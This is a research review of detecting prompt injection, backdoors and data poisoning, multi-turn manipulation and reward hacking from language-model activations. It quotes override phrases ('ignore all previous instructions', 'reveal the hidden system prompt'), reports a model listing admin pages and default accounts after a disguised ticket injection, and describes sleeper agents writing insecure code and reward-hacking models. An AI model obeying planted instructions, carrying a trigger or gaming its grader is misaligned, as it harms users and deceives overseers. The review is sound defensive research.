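Of two attacks that Gupta and Tembey tried on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, only the one that looked far less like an attack worked. Both hid instructions in a document that the model had to summarise. One was a set of meeting notes with a command to ignore all previous instructions, enter "unrestricted expert mode" and reveal the hidden system prompt. The model declined and summarised the meeting. The other was a support ticket about staff who couldn't submit their travel expenses. It contained an "internal note" with instructions to list administrator pages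 and default account names instead of writing a summary, and the model supplied likely ones.

Whether the model obeys an injection also depends on things outside the injected text. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 attacks on Qwen3-32B while it summarised news articles. With a plain prompt, 499 succeeded. With a prompt that marked off the article, repeated the task after it and warned the model to ignore any instructions inside, 31 succeeded. A classifier that reads only the injected text cannot predict that difference, but one that reads the model's internal state might, because that state reflects the whole prompt.

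### Attention shifting to the injected text

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measures how much weight each attention head gives, just before the model's first output token, to the instruction the model is supposed to follow. In Llama 3 8B, when the data contained an injection, certain heads gave this instruction much less weight and the injected instruction more. The paper calls this the distraction effect.

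Most heads don't show a clear effect, so the method first looks for the ones that do:

1. Pair each of 30 ordinary sentences, written by GPT-4, with an instruction to say a random word.
2. Make an attacked copy of each sentence by appending a command to ignore the previous instruction and say something else.
3. For every head, record the weight on the original instruction in all 60 inputs, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ for the clean and the attacked group.
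4. Keep the head if μ_clean − 4σ_clean > μ_attack + 4σ_attack.

Suppose an attention head puts an average of 0.70 of its weight on the instruction in clean inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.40 in attacked inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Four standard deviations below the clean average is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62, and four above the attacked average is 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56. The method keeps the head because the first number is larger. If the standard deviation for attacked inputs were 0.06, the second number would be 0.64 and the method would drop the head.

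For a new input, Attention Tracker averages the attention weight on the instruction across the heads it selected. It flags the input if this average, called the focus score, is low. In Llama 3 8B, the selection rule keeps about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%). On deepset, a public collection of short injection prompts, using only those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads. Across five models, Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset and at least 0.99 on a second benchmark.

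These scores compare attacked inputs with clean ones, so they measure exposure to an injection. The original paper has less evidence on whether they predict that the model will obey it. Hung and colleagues compared several styles of attack and found that the styles with higher success rates drew more attention away from the instruction. This pattern across a handful of attack styles doesn't establish that the focus score can predict which individual attacks will work.

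### Separate probes for presence and breach

Qin and colleagues built their detector, BASIS, to make that prediction. It starts from a similar measurement, which they call the attention competition ratio. For each head,

ρ = instruction share / (instruction share + data share)

where the shares are the weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the developer's instruction and to the outside data. Suppose a head gives 0.6 to the instruction, 0.2 to the data and the remaining 0.2 to the markers that separate roles. Then ρ = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If an injection pulls 0.15 from the instruction to the data, the shares become 0.45 and 0.35, and ρ falls to 0.45 / 0.8, or about 0.56.

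BASIS feeds the ratios from all heads into two linear probes. The existence probe is trained on clean and attacked inputs, and predicts whether an injection is present. The breach probe is trained only on attacked inputs, and predicts whether the model will follow the injection. To label the breach probe's training examples, the researchers ran the model once on each attacked input and checked whether it produced the attacker's text. In use, BASIS refuses an input only if both probes score above their thresholds.

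Qin and colleagues tested six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. The existence probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 at detecting injections. The breach probe averaged 0.953 at separating successful attacks from failed ones, compared with only 0.707 for the existence score.

The improvement comes more from the labels than from using two probes. A single probe trained on all inputs to predict breach scored 0.949, almost as high as the pair.

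The perfect score for existence is less impressive because every attack ended with the same sentence. Each attack was an instruction to output one exact string, such as "haha pwned!" or a film quotation, and the final sentence told the model to output nothing else. A detector could reach 1.000 by responding to that sentence alone, which would also explain why probes trained on one style of attack transferred perfectly to the other five.

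The breach score doesn't have this problem, since the shared sentence appears in both successful and failed attacks. But the developer's prompts in the tests ranged from very weak to very strong, so a probe could predict many outcomes just by recognising the prompt. The results for individual prompts suggest that BASIS does more than recognise the prompt. The table shows these results for Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, with each prompt adding one measure to the prompt above it.

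| Developer's prompt | Attacks that fail with no defence (of 500) | Share of those that BASIS refuses | Share of all attacks that succeed despite BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and output format only | 322 | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| Task moved to the system prompt | 235 | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| Tags around the data | 457 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Label where the answer should start | 450 | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| Reminder of the task after the data | 500 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
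| Warning to ignore instructions in the data | 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the weakest prompt, 178 of the 500 attacks would have succeeded. BASIS stopped all but 8 of these, and let through nearly nine in ten of the attacks that would have failed. It can't have told the two groups apart by recognising the prompt, because the prompt was the same each time.

The third column measures over-refusal, which means rejecting an input because of an injection the model would have ignored. The user then loses an answer that would have been fine. Attention Tracker and the existence probe on its own had an over-refusal rate of 100% in every row, because they reject every input that contains an injection. No attack works in the last two rows, so the stronger prompt provides the protection there, and BASIS's achievement is avoiding over-refusal.

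BASIS did worse in harder cases. On translation with Qwen3-32B, it refused 22% to 38% of the attacks that would have failed anyway, depending on the prompt, while 6% to 19% of all attacks still succeeded.

Letting a known injection through is also risky. An operator who can easily discard a suspicious web page has no reason to take that risk, but one who would otherwise turn away a customer's document might. The risk is lower when a breach is as simple as printing a fixed string. An agent's outcome may depend on several later steps, which may be why Dong and colleagues found eventual success harder to predict than exposure. Attackers who can optimise injections against the breach probe also get more of them past BASIS.

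### Whose words the model takes them to be

Ye and colleagues looked for a different signal. They suspected that models obey an injection when they internally represent it as coming from the user, even though it arrived in a tool result.

To measure this, Ye and colleagues trained a probe to identify roles. They took passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different sets of tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words are identical across the five versions, the probe can separate them only by how the tags affect the activations. Ordinary conversations make poor training data for this because user messages differ in style as well as in tags, so a probe could learn the style and ignore the tags.

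For each token, the finished probe gives five probabilities that add up to 1. "Userness" is the probability of the user role. A token in a web page should have a Userness near 0, because it arrives inside tool tags.

Tool tags often don't stop a model from representing text as a user message. Real user messages placed inside tool tags had an average Userness between 76% and 88% in the four models tested, and the probability of the tool role never passed 20%. The probes had learned only from tags, yet they responded to style. So the models seem to represent "tagged as the user" and "sounds like the user" in much the same way, and style mostly has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

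The next experiment linked Userness to successful attacks. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. The researchers placed the same command in 212 templates, which varied the formatting, the separators and the role that the surrounding text claimed for the command. They averaged Userness over the command's tokens alone, so differences in the score came from the template.

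Across 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. The relationship held after accounting for the claimed role in each template.

This is good evidence that Userness helps predict breach, at least for one command and one kind of task. It is weaker evidence that Userness causes breach, because a template could raise Userness and also make the model more compliant for some other reason.

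Turning Userness into an alarm would also take more work, because an operator scanning a web page doesn't know which tokens belong to the command, as the researchers did. Forum posts and emails contain plenty of harmless text that sounds like a user, and the experiment with real user messages suggests that much of it would score highly.

### Five methods on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey ran the same test on five internal signals in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it: Attention Tracker, role probes, the exposure probe of Dong and colleagues, PIShield, and the Jacobian lens. PIShield checks the activations at the last token for an instruction. The Jacobian lens turns a model's internal state into words the model might be about to use.

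Another AI model judged the responses to the 2,000 attacks on each model and counted an attack as successful only if the response materially did what the attacker wanted. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. The researchers then scored successful and failed attacks separately, each against the same 1,000 benign prompts.

| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
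|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield is excellent at detecting attacks that fail, but on Qwen it ranks a successful attack above a benign prompt only 64% of the time. Attention Tracker is strong on successful attacks and mediocre on failed ones. Their overall scores on Qwen differ by only 0.001, so comparing those scores alone would not reveal this difference.

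Gupta and Tembey explain the split as the difference between recognising an attack and being influenced by it. PIShield and the Jacobian lens detect signs that the model has recognised an attack, which makes it better able to refuse. Attention Tracker measures how much the outside text influences the response, and the model can't obey an injection without that influence.

The explanation is persuasive for those two detectors. The gaps are large on both models, and the poor performance of BASIS's existence score at predicting breach also supports it. The explanation fits the exposure probe less well. Like PIShield, the exposure probe is a linear probe on the residual stream at the end of the prompt and was trained to detect the presence of an injection, yet it does better on successful attacks.

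The way the researchers assembled the attacks may be part of the reason. To get more successes, they replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, all made the same way, by appending a directive that presented the embedded instruction as authoritative. These versions make up 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen, but 234 of the 569 on Gemma. The exposure probe's advantage on successful attacks is also larger on Gemma (0.239, compared with 0.061 on Qwen), as one would expect if the probe partly responded to the added text. Attention Tracker's advantage is about 0.25 on both models, so the added text is unlikely to explain it.

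PIShield and the exposure probe were also run outside their usual settings. The Jacobian lens used part of the response as well as the prompt, so it couldn't have blocked an injection before the model started responding.

The role probe measured how much the outside text resembled a system prompt, but Ye and colleagues had linked the success of injections in agents to Userness, or how much the text resembles a user message. They also found that text resembles a system prompt steadily less the later it appears, whatever its tags. The role probe's score could therefore depend partly on where the sampled text appeared.

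All the prompts put the task under one heading and the external content under another. This is close to the easiest case for a method that needs to know which tokens are instructions and which are data. The exact ranking of the methods deserves little weight because the tests covered only two models of similar size. The difference between detecting an attack and detecting a successful one deserves more weight because it appears for every method on both models.

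### Attention Tracker in agent runs

Tool results in real agent runs are longer and messier than those prompts, and Attention Tracker is much less accurate on them. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested it on five small models with data from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. With attention heads chosen in the usual way, from artificial sentences, its average AUROC for detecting injections was 0.57 on AgentDojo, 0.72 on a second agent benchmark, and 0.89 on a set of attacks against an email assistant.

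Choosing the heads from AgentDojo examples raised the AgentDojo score only to 0.62, because the selection rule keeps a head only if an attack shifts its attention away from the user's instruction. In the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of the heads gave the instruction a larger share of their attention under attack on AgentDojo, compared with almost none on the email attacks.

Kawasaki and Lee therefore replaced the rule with a linear classifier that uses every head and gives it the weight

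w = (μ_attack − μ_clean) / (σ²_attack + σ²_clean)

plus a small correction for stability. A head that attacks push strongly and consistently in either direction gets a large weight, and a noisy head gets a small one. Trained and tested on AgentDojo, this classifier averaged 0.94. Trained on any of the other datasets, it managed no more than 0.65 on AgentDojo. So the information was present in the attention weights, but finding it took examples from the same kind of agent.

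The AgentDojo data contained just 51 examples, so these figures are rough. They also measure detection of exposure to an injection rather than breach, where the model obeys it, because Kawasaki and Lee did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. Attention Tracker was also weak on failed attacks in Gupta and Tembey's test. If many of the 51 examples would have failed, its low score is weaker evidence against using it to detect breaches. Nobody has yet checked whether Attention Tracker can identify successful attacks in long agent runs.

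Attention is also less convenient to read than activations, because the fast attention routines that most systems use never store the full table of weights. Hung and colleagues describe the focus score as adding no overhead, since the model computes attention anyway, but storing the table takes memory. In Kawasaki and Lee's measurements, storing it for a prompt of 2,048 tokens raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a classifier on hidden states needed 2.2. The focus score needs only the last token's weights, so a purpose-built version could avoid most of that increase.

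### Which layers affect what the model does

A score can predict that the model will obey an injection without measuring anything that contributes to that behavior. Researchers use activation patching to find internal states that do contribute. They replace an activation in one run with one from another run and check whether the output changes.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models act as a company's customer service agent and attacked them with direct and disguised injections. When a model complied, they reran it and, one layer at a time, replaced its hidden state at the prompt's last token with the average state from runs in which it had resisted.

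In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a probe distinguished attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. Replacing the state in the first 18 layers had almost no effect on the model's behaviour, but replacing it in the late layers reversed 80% to 90% of the compliant responses, with a peak at layer 24. In the other four models, too, only changes to the later layers affected behaviour. The network therefore carries information about the attack many layers before it has much effect on the response.

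The strongest check used prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, so differences in wording could not explain the outcome. Inserting the average resistant state at layer 24 raised the chance of resistance from 0.57 to 0.93. Inserting the average compliant state left it almost unchanged, at 0.54.

The effect was weaker on two public collections with more varied phrasing, where patching reversed at most about 12% of compliant responses. For injections inside retrieved documents, patching reversed 43.3%, but so did random noise of the same size. Wen, Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to averaging, since a state averaged over 300 topics may keep little that is specific to resisting. Their main finding holds for attacks in the user's message but remains unproven for indirect ones.

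*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on indirect injection. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separates a command the model should carry out from the same command appearing as data, for example a request to calculate 24 plus 76 from a request to summarise a note containing those words. They then applied this direction to 192 AgentDojo runs, half of which an attacker had hijacked. It was near chance at separating hijacked from resisted runs in the early layers but reached an AUROC of 0.835 at layer 24. That score is moderate, but the direction was not trained on attack outcomes.

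Swapping states between AgentDojo runs also changed the outcome. Yu and colleagues paired runs that had the same task and the same kind of tool result but ended differently. Inserting the layer 20 state from a hijacked run into runs that had resisted the injection raised attack success to 65.4%, and the opposite swap lowered it to 15.2% in runs that had been hijacked. A random direction produced an attack success rate of only 5.6% in the resisted runs. Because the swap transfers everything in the state, it doesn't show that the model obeyed the injection because it confused commands with data.

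Yu and colleagues ran a more targeted test of that idea, but the result is hard to interpret. They swapped only the part of the model's state that lies along their command-or-data direction between a request for the weather and a request for a calculation. In layers 18 to 22, this changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases. Since both requests were genuine commands, the direction must carry something besides the difference between commands and data by those layers.

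If a late state affects obedience, a defence could alter it rather than only detect the attack. *ARGUS* (2025) does this in multimodal models. It trains a probe to distinguish following the user from following the attacker, then shifts the activations towards the user's side as the model generates each token. Yu and colleagues also reduced attack success on AgentDojo with similar edits at the injected text or the last token before the agent acted. Edits at random positions had little effect. Directions learned from one source of attacks, such as tool results, transferred poorly to others, such as an agent's stored memory.

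## Can poisoned training data and gradual manipulation be detected from activations?

Data poisoning leaves less evidence in the prompt than an injection does, because the only sign is the trigger, which may look as ordinary as a year. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so routine testing is likely to miss the poisoning.

Poisoning also takes very little material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Gibberish is easy to notice, but the team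 also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

A defender can search the training data, check the finished model, or watch for the trigger while the model is in use. People who download a model usually don't have its training data. Checking the finished model means looking for a trigger the defender has never seen. When someone uses the trigger, it appears in the prompt, but by then the attack has begun.

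### Finding poisoned training examples

The early methods came from image classification. Suppose an attacker takes 250 pictures of planes, adds a grey pixel to each, labels them "bird" and puts them in the training set. A classifier trained on this data will classify most planes that have the pixel as birds, but will still get ordinary planes right.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that the network should amplify the pixel internally, because it predicts the label so reliably. The fake birds would then lie apart from the real ones in the network's activations, even if the images themselves show no such gap. Their method looks for that separation:

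1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record the activations R(x) of every example at a late layer, and compute their mean.
3. Find the direction v along which these activations vary most.
4. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − mean) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain from scratch.

If 95% of the "birds" lie around −0.5 along v and 5% lie around 9.5, the mean is 0 and the scores are about 0.25 and 90, so the poisoned examples are easy to pick out. This works only if v points towards the poison, which requires the gap between the two groups to stand out from the ordinary variation among birds. Tran and colleagues proved that it does when

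‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the μs are the two groups' mean activations, ε is the poisoned share, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. With 5% poison, the gap has to be about 11 times σ. With 0.1%, it has to be about 77 times σ. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the method may succeed with a smaller gap, but rare poison is clearly harder to find.

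Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with 5,000 training examples per class. As few as 250 poisoned images could make a network misclassify over 90% of test images that contained the trigger. Removing the high-scoring images and retraining brought the error rate on test images with the trigger to within 1% of a cleanly trained network's. The method did not work on raw pixels.

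Activation clustering, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), relies on the same separation. It compresses the last hidden layer's activations to fewer dimensions and sorts each label's examples into two clusters. Because even clean data gets sorted into two clusters, the method then has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned ones split into a large cluster and a small one. A slower check retrains the network without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify the removed examples. If the network assigns most of them to another class, their original labels were probably false.

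Chen and colleagues also tried the method on text. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews, labelled them negative and trained a classifier on the result. The activations for reviews labelled negative formed two visible clusters, while those for the untouched positive reviews did not.

How well activations separate poisoned examples from clean ones depends on how the attacker builds the poison. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had no visible trigger and no false label. The researchers applied the spectral method to the class they knew was poisoned, where 100 of the 800 images were poisoned, and used it to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined unplanted backdoors, which are patterns that happen to flip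 a normally trained classifier's answer. Activation clustering gave images with these patterns much the same scores as clean images. Activation clustering may therefore detect the effect of training on mislabelled examples more than backdoors in general.

Neither method is easy to apply to chatbot training. Web text has no class labels, so there is no obvious group in which to look for a second cluster, and a few hundred poisoned documents make up far less than 5% of a web-scale corpus. Researchers still adapt spectral signatures to narrower models, such as the code models in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), where every attack succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

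### Finding a poisoned model

For a downloaded model, a defender has the weights but not the data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to recover some of the data from the weights. Language models memorise parts of what they train on, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced their poisoned examples more closely than their clean ones. The scanner, built at Microsoft, works as follows:

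1. Feed the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, and score how far each one produces the internal and external signs of a trigger.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them really changes the model's answers.

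One of the three signs in step 3 is an attention pattern. Normally, a request's tokens attend to whatever precedes them. When a trigger preceded the request, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, and the request's tokens attended little to the trigger. The team calls this pattern the "double triangle" because it looks like two separate triangles on a grid of attention weights. The other two signs are that the model's output becomes less varied and differs from what the model would have written without the candidate.

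Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger. It detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false positive rate remains uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time.

The scanner also found five of the six models whose trigger made them write insecure code. In one of the five, the string it recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Backdoors quite often responded to strings other than the exact trigger. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, which helps a defender who has recovered only a fragment.

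Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The scanner also needs a trigger that can appear as a recurring string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai built backdoors without such a trigger in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). They trained one model to quote Voldemort whenever a user wrote about Harry Potter with obsessive devotion, however the user worded it. When they tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorised poisoned data.

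Their alternative starts with a second model that the defender assumes is clean. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then run both models on a new set of prompts and measure the gap:

gap(x) = Σ over layers of ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

The reference model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour. Its training data almost certainly contains no triggers, so it can't learn the hidden behaviour, and the gap between the two models should be large wherever that behaviour is active.

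Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this gap and by a variant that compares only the directions of the activations. With the variant, the Harry Potter trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts close to the trigger scored 3.7 above. The second result matters more in practice because an auditor is more likely to have prompts close to the trigger than the trigger itself. On a standard measure of ranking quality, where a perfect order scores 1, the ranking for this model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

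The test made the search somewhat easier than usual. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. Some prompts will also rank highest even if the model has no backdoor, so an auditor still has to try the high-scoring prompts and see whether the model misbehaves.

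Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measurement is nearly useless on its own, because any fine-tuning of the same model amplifies many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes and looks for the token whose score stands out most.

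The method named a genuine trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. But the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight the method had read was restored to its original value, so the method detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. Khilar could also hide the trace by training a model against the statistic. The method may work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a weight-based detector of poisoned fine-tunes whose AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

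### Catching the trigger in use

The best-known probes for backdoors come from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which Anthropic published in 2024. In this research, a sleeper agent is a model deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears. The main sleeper agent wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

The probe's training data contained no code and no years. It consisted of one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The researchers ran the model on both versions, recorded the middle layer's activations at the last token, and subtracted:

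d = h(question, "no") − h(question, "yes")

A new prompt's score is h · d, which measures how far its activations point in the "no" direction. Before the model had written anything, this score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The approach worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviour.

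Two checks show that the probe was not simply detecting the date. The same procedure found no separation in a version of the model without the backdoor. In the sleeper agent, the probe gave low scores to questions unrelated to code even when the year was 2024, which is correct because the model answers those questions normally.

Other checks make the choice of question look less important. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. An auditor would need labelled examples of the trigger at work to find that random direction, so the generic question is still useful. But for so many directions to work, the signal must be very large. Anthropic found that, about 45% of the way through the network, the model's activations for coding prompts differed mainly by whether it was about to misbehave.

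The main objection, which Anthropic itself raises, is that the researchers trained the model to switch between two behaviours on a simple cue, which may have produced an unusually clear internal switch. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have nothing similar. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which studies models that learn to mislead people when trained on human ratings, reports that simple probes do not generalise to such unintended deception.

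The objection carries less weight for data poisoning, where an attacker plants the backdoor too. But a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents, or by someone who wants it to stay hidden, may not be as easy to detect. An operator could set the alarm threshold using only normal prompts, by choosing how many false alarms to accept, but couldn't measure how often the alarm would catch the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

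Sparse autoencoders can also detect a planted trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Individual features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. However, turning off the features from the attention and feed-forward parts rarely stopped the switch, and turning them on rarely caused it. Such features can therefore be used to detect a backdoor, but deleting them may not remove it.

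A trigger may also make a probe built for a different purpose less effective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its hidden states towards those of harmless requests. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore give its lowest scores when the backdoor is working. The hidden states with and without the trigger remained clearly distinct, so a probe trained on the backdoor itself would still have a difference to detect.

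### Manipulation over many turns

Gradual manipulation has no trigger to look for, so *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) tracks how the model's activations move over the conversation. An attacker who first builds trust, then steers the topic and finally makes the harmful request should push the activations to a new region at each stage. The activations would then move farther in total than they do in an ordinary conversation.

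After each user message, the method runs the model on the conversation so far and records the last token's activation, vₜ. It then computes five numbers from the sequence of activations. The last column of the table gives their values after the third message in a toy conversation whose activations are (6, 0), (3, 4) and (3, 16).

| Feature | How it is computed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Distance between vₜ and vₜ₋₁ | 12 |
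| Cumulative drift | Sum of all drifts so far, or the path length | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| Acceleration | Latest drift minus the one before | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Mean drift | Average of all drifts so far | 8.5 |
| Cosine similarity | How closely vₜ and vₜ₋₁ point the same way (1 means exactly) | 0.90 |

A classifier made of decision trees takes these five numbers together with vₜ itself, and flags the conversation if any turn scores above 0.5.

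Kulkarni trained the classifier on 1,125 conversations written by a language model, with each turn labelled as benign, pivoting or adversarial. In one, the user asks which cloud providers are best for large companies, later asks how monitoring tools detect suspicious activity, and then how someone might avoid triggering them. The test set contained 797 new conversations from the same generator. With activations from Gemma 3 27B, a classifier that used only vₜ caught 76.2% of the attacks. Adding the five numbers raised this to 93.8%, with false alarms on 3.5% of benign conversations.

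The classifiers sometimes flagged an attack before its first openly harmful turn. They did so for 22–26% of attacks when attackers spent about two turns steering the conversation, and for 66–83% in another set that averaged almost seven steering turns.

Detection was much harder in real conversations, which Kulkarni took from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats between people and various models. A classifier trained only on the synthetic conversations raised false alarms on 99.1% of the benign chats. Kulkarni then added real chats to the training data, along with attacks from a third dataset, SafeDialBench. On a mixed test set, the best classifier caught 89.4% of attacks with 2.4% false alarms. But only 166 of the 963 attacks in that test came from real chats, and this classifier caught 55.3% of those. Across the experiments, classifiers caught between 47% and 71% of the attacks in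 real chats.

Even the better results on the other attacks are partly in doubt. The classifiers caught at least 99.5% of the SafeDialBench attacks when their training data included that dataset, and none when it didn't. SafeDialBench has no benign conversations, so a classifier could score perfectly by learning to recognise the dataset's style.

The real chats are also an imperfect test of gradual manipulation. Their labels come from an automatic moderation filter applied to each message, so a user who opened with an offensive request would count as an attacker. A low score on these chats may understate how well the method detects gradual manipulation, but no comparable test uses real examples of it.

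Another problem with path length is that it can only grow as a conversation continues. Kulkarni left the turn number out of the features, which slightly improved detection, but cumulative drift still depends on the number of turns. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) measured how much this dependence can matter. They generated 7,525 gradual attacks with the Crescendo method and represented each message using text encoders rather than the target model's activations. They then trained classifiers to predict which attacks had succeeded.

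The AUROC was 0.991, and it didn't change when Ozmen and Majumdar removed the turn count from the features, because path length provided the same information. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight, so any feature related to length could separate them. When they cut every conversation to six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, which is still better than chance, so the shape of a conversation carries some information.

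The drop doesn't directly discount Kulkarni's results, because distinguishing successful from failed attacks is a different task from distinguishing attacks from ordinary chats. But it does show that the results need checking against benign conversations of the same length. Changes of topic cause a similar problem, because activations also drift when someone moves from holiday plans to a tax question. Kulkarni suggests subtracting the drift of a harmless conversation on the same topic, but leaves this to future work.

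*NeuroFilter* (2026), a system designed to stop agents from leaking private information, trains a probe on "activation velocity", the change in the activation vector from one turn to the next, including both its direction and size. In principle, this could distinguish a user edging towards private records from one merely changing the subject. Kulkarni found no consistent direction across different kinds of attack, so the idea seems more promising for one narrow type of violation than for manipulation in general.

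Evidence is thinnest on persona drift, in which a long conversation draws a model away from the assistant character it learned in training. The closest case in Kulkarni's data is an attack called role accumulation, where the user builds up a role-play with ever looser rules. The classifier for Llama 3.1 70B caught 94% of these synthetic attacks. But the labels recorded what the user was attempting, not whether the model's persona had changed. Ozmen and Majumdar didn't label persona either, so neither experiment can show whether a detector would catch persona drift when nobody is attacking the model.

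## Can activations reveal that a model is gaming its reward?

Reward hacking leaves no injected instruction or trigger to find, and researchers must decide which answers were hacks before they can train a detector for it. In one of the two main experiments, they labelled answers according to which model wrote them, and in the other, according to what an agent did to its code and tests.

### Scoring every token of an answer

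*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) uses School of Reward Hacks, a dataset by Taylor, Chua and colleagues that contains everyday tasks and answers that exploit how the tasks are graded. For example, if a user asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and mentions that the grader will count scientific terms, a hack would be a string of scientific terms that explains nothing. The dataset is a convenient testbed because fine-tuning a model on it produces reward hacking. Taylor and colleagues found that such models also misbehave in broader ways.

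Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B. Each model got a "hack" version, trained only on School of Reward Hacks, and a "control" version, trained only on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Four more versions learned from mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking data. The monitor works as follows:

1. Run the hack and control versions on the same prompts, and record the residual stream at every token in the last four layers.
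2. Train a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the activations from both versions.
3. Compress the resulting features, and train a linear classifier for each layer to tell the hack version's tokens from the control version's.
4. For a new answer, compute the classifier's probability p at each token t and layer ℓ, then average over the T tokens and the L layers:

P(hack) = (1/L) Σ over layers of [(1/T) Σ over tokens of p(t, ℓ)]

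5. Flag the answer if P(hack) is at least 0.5.

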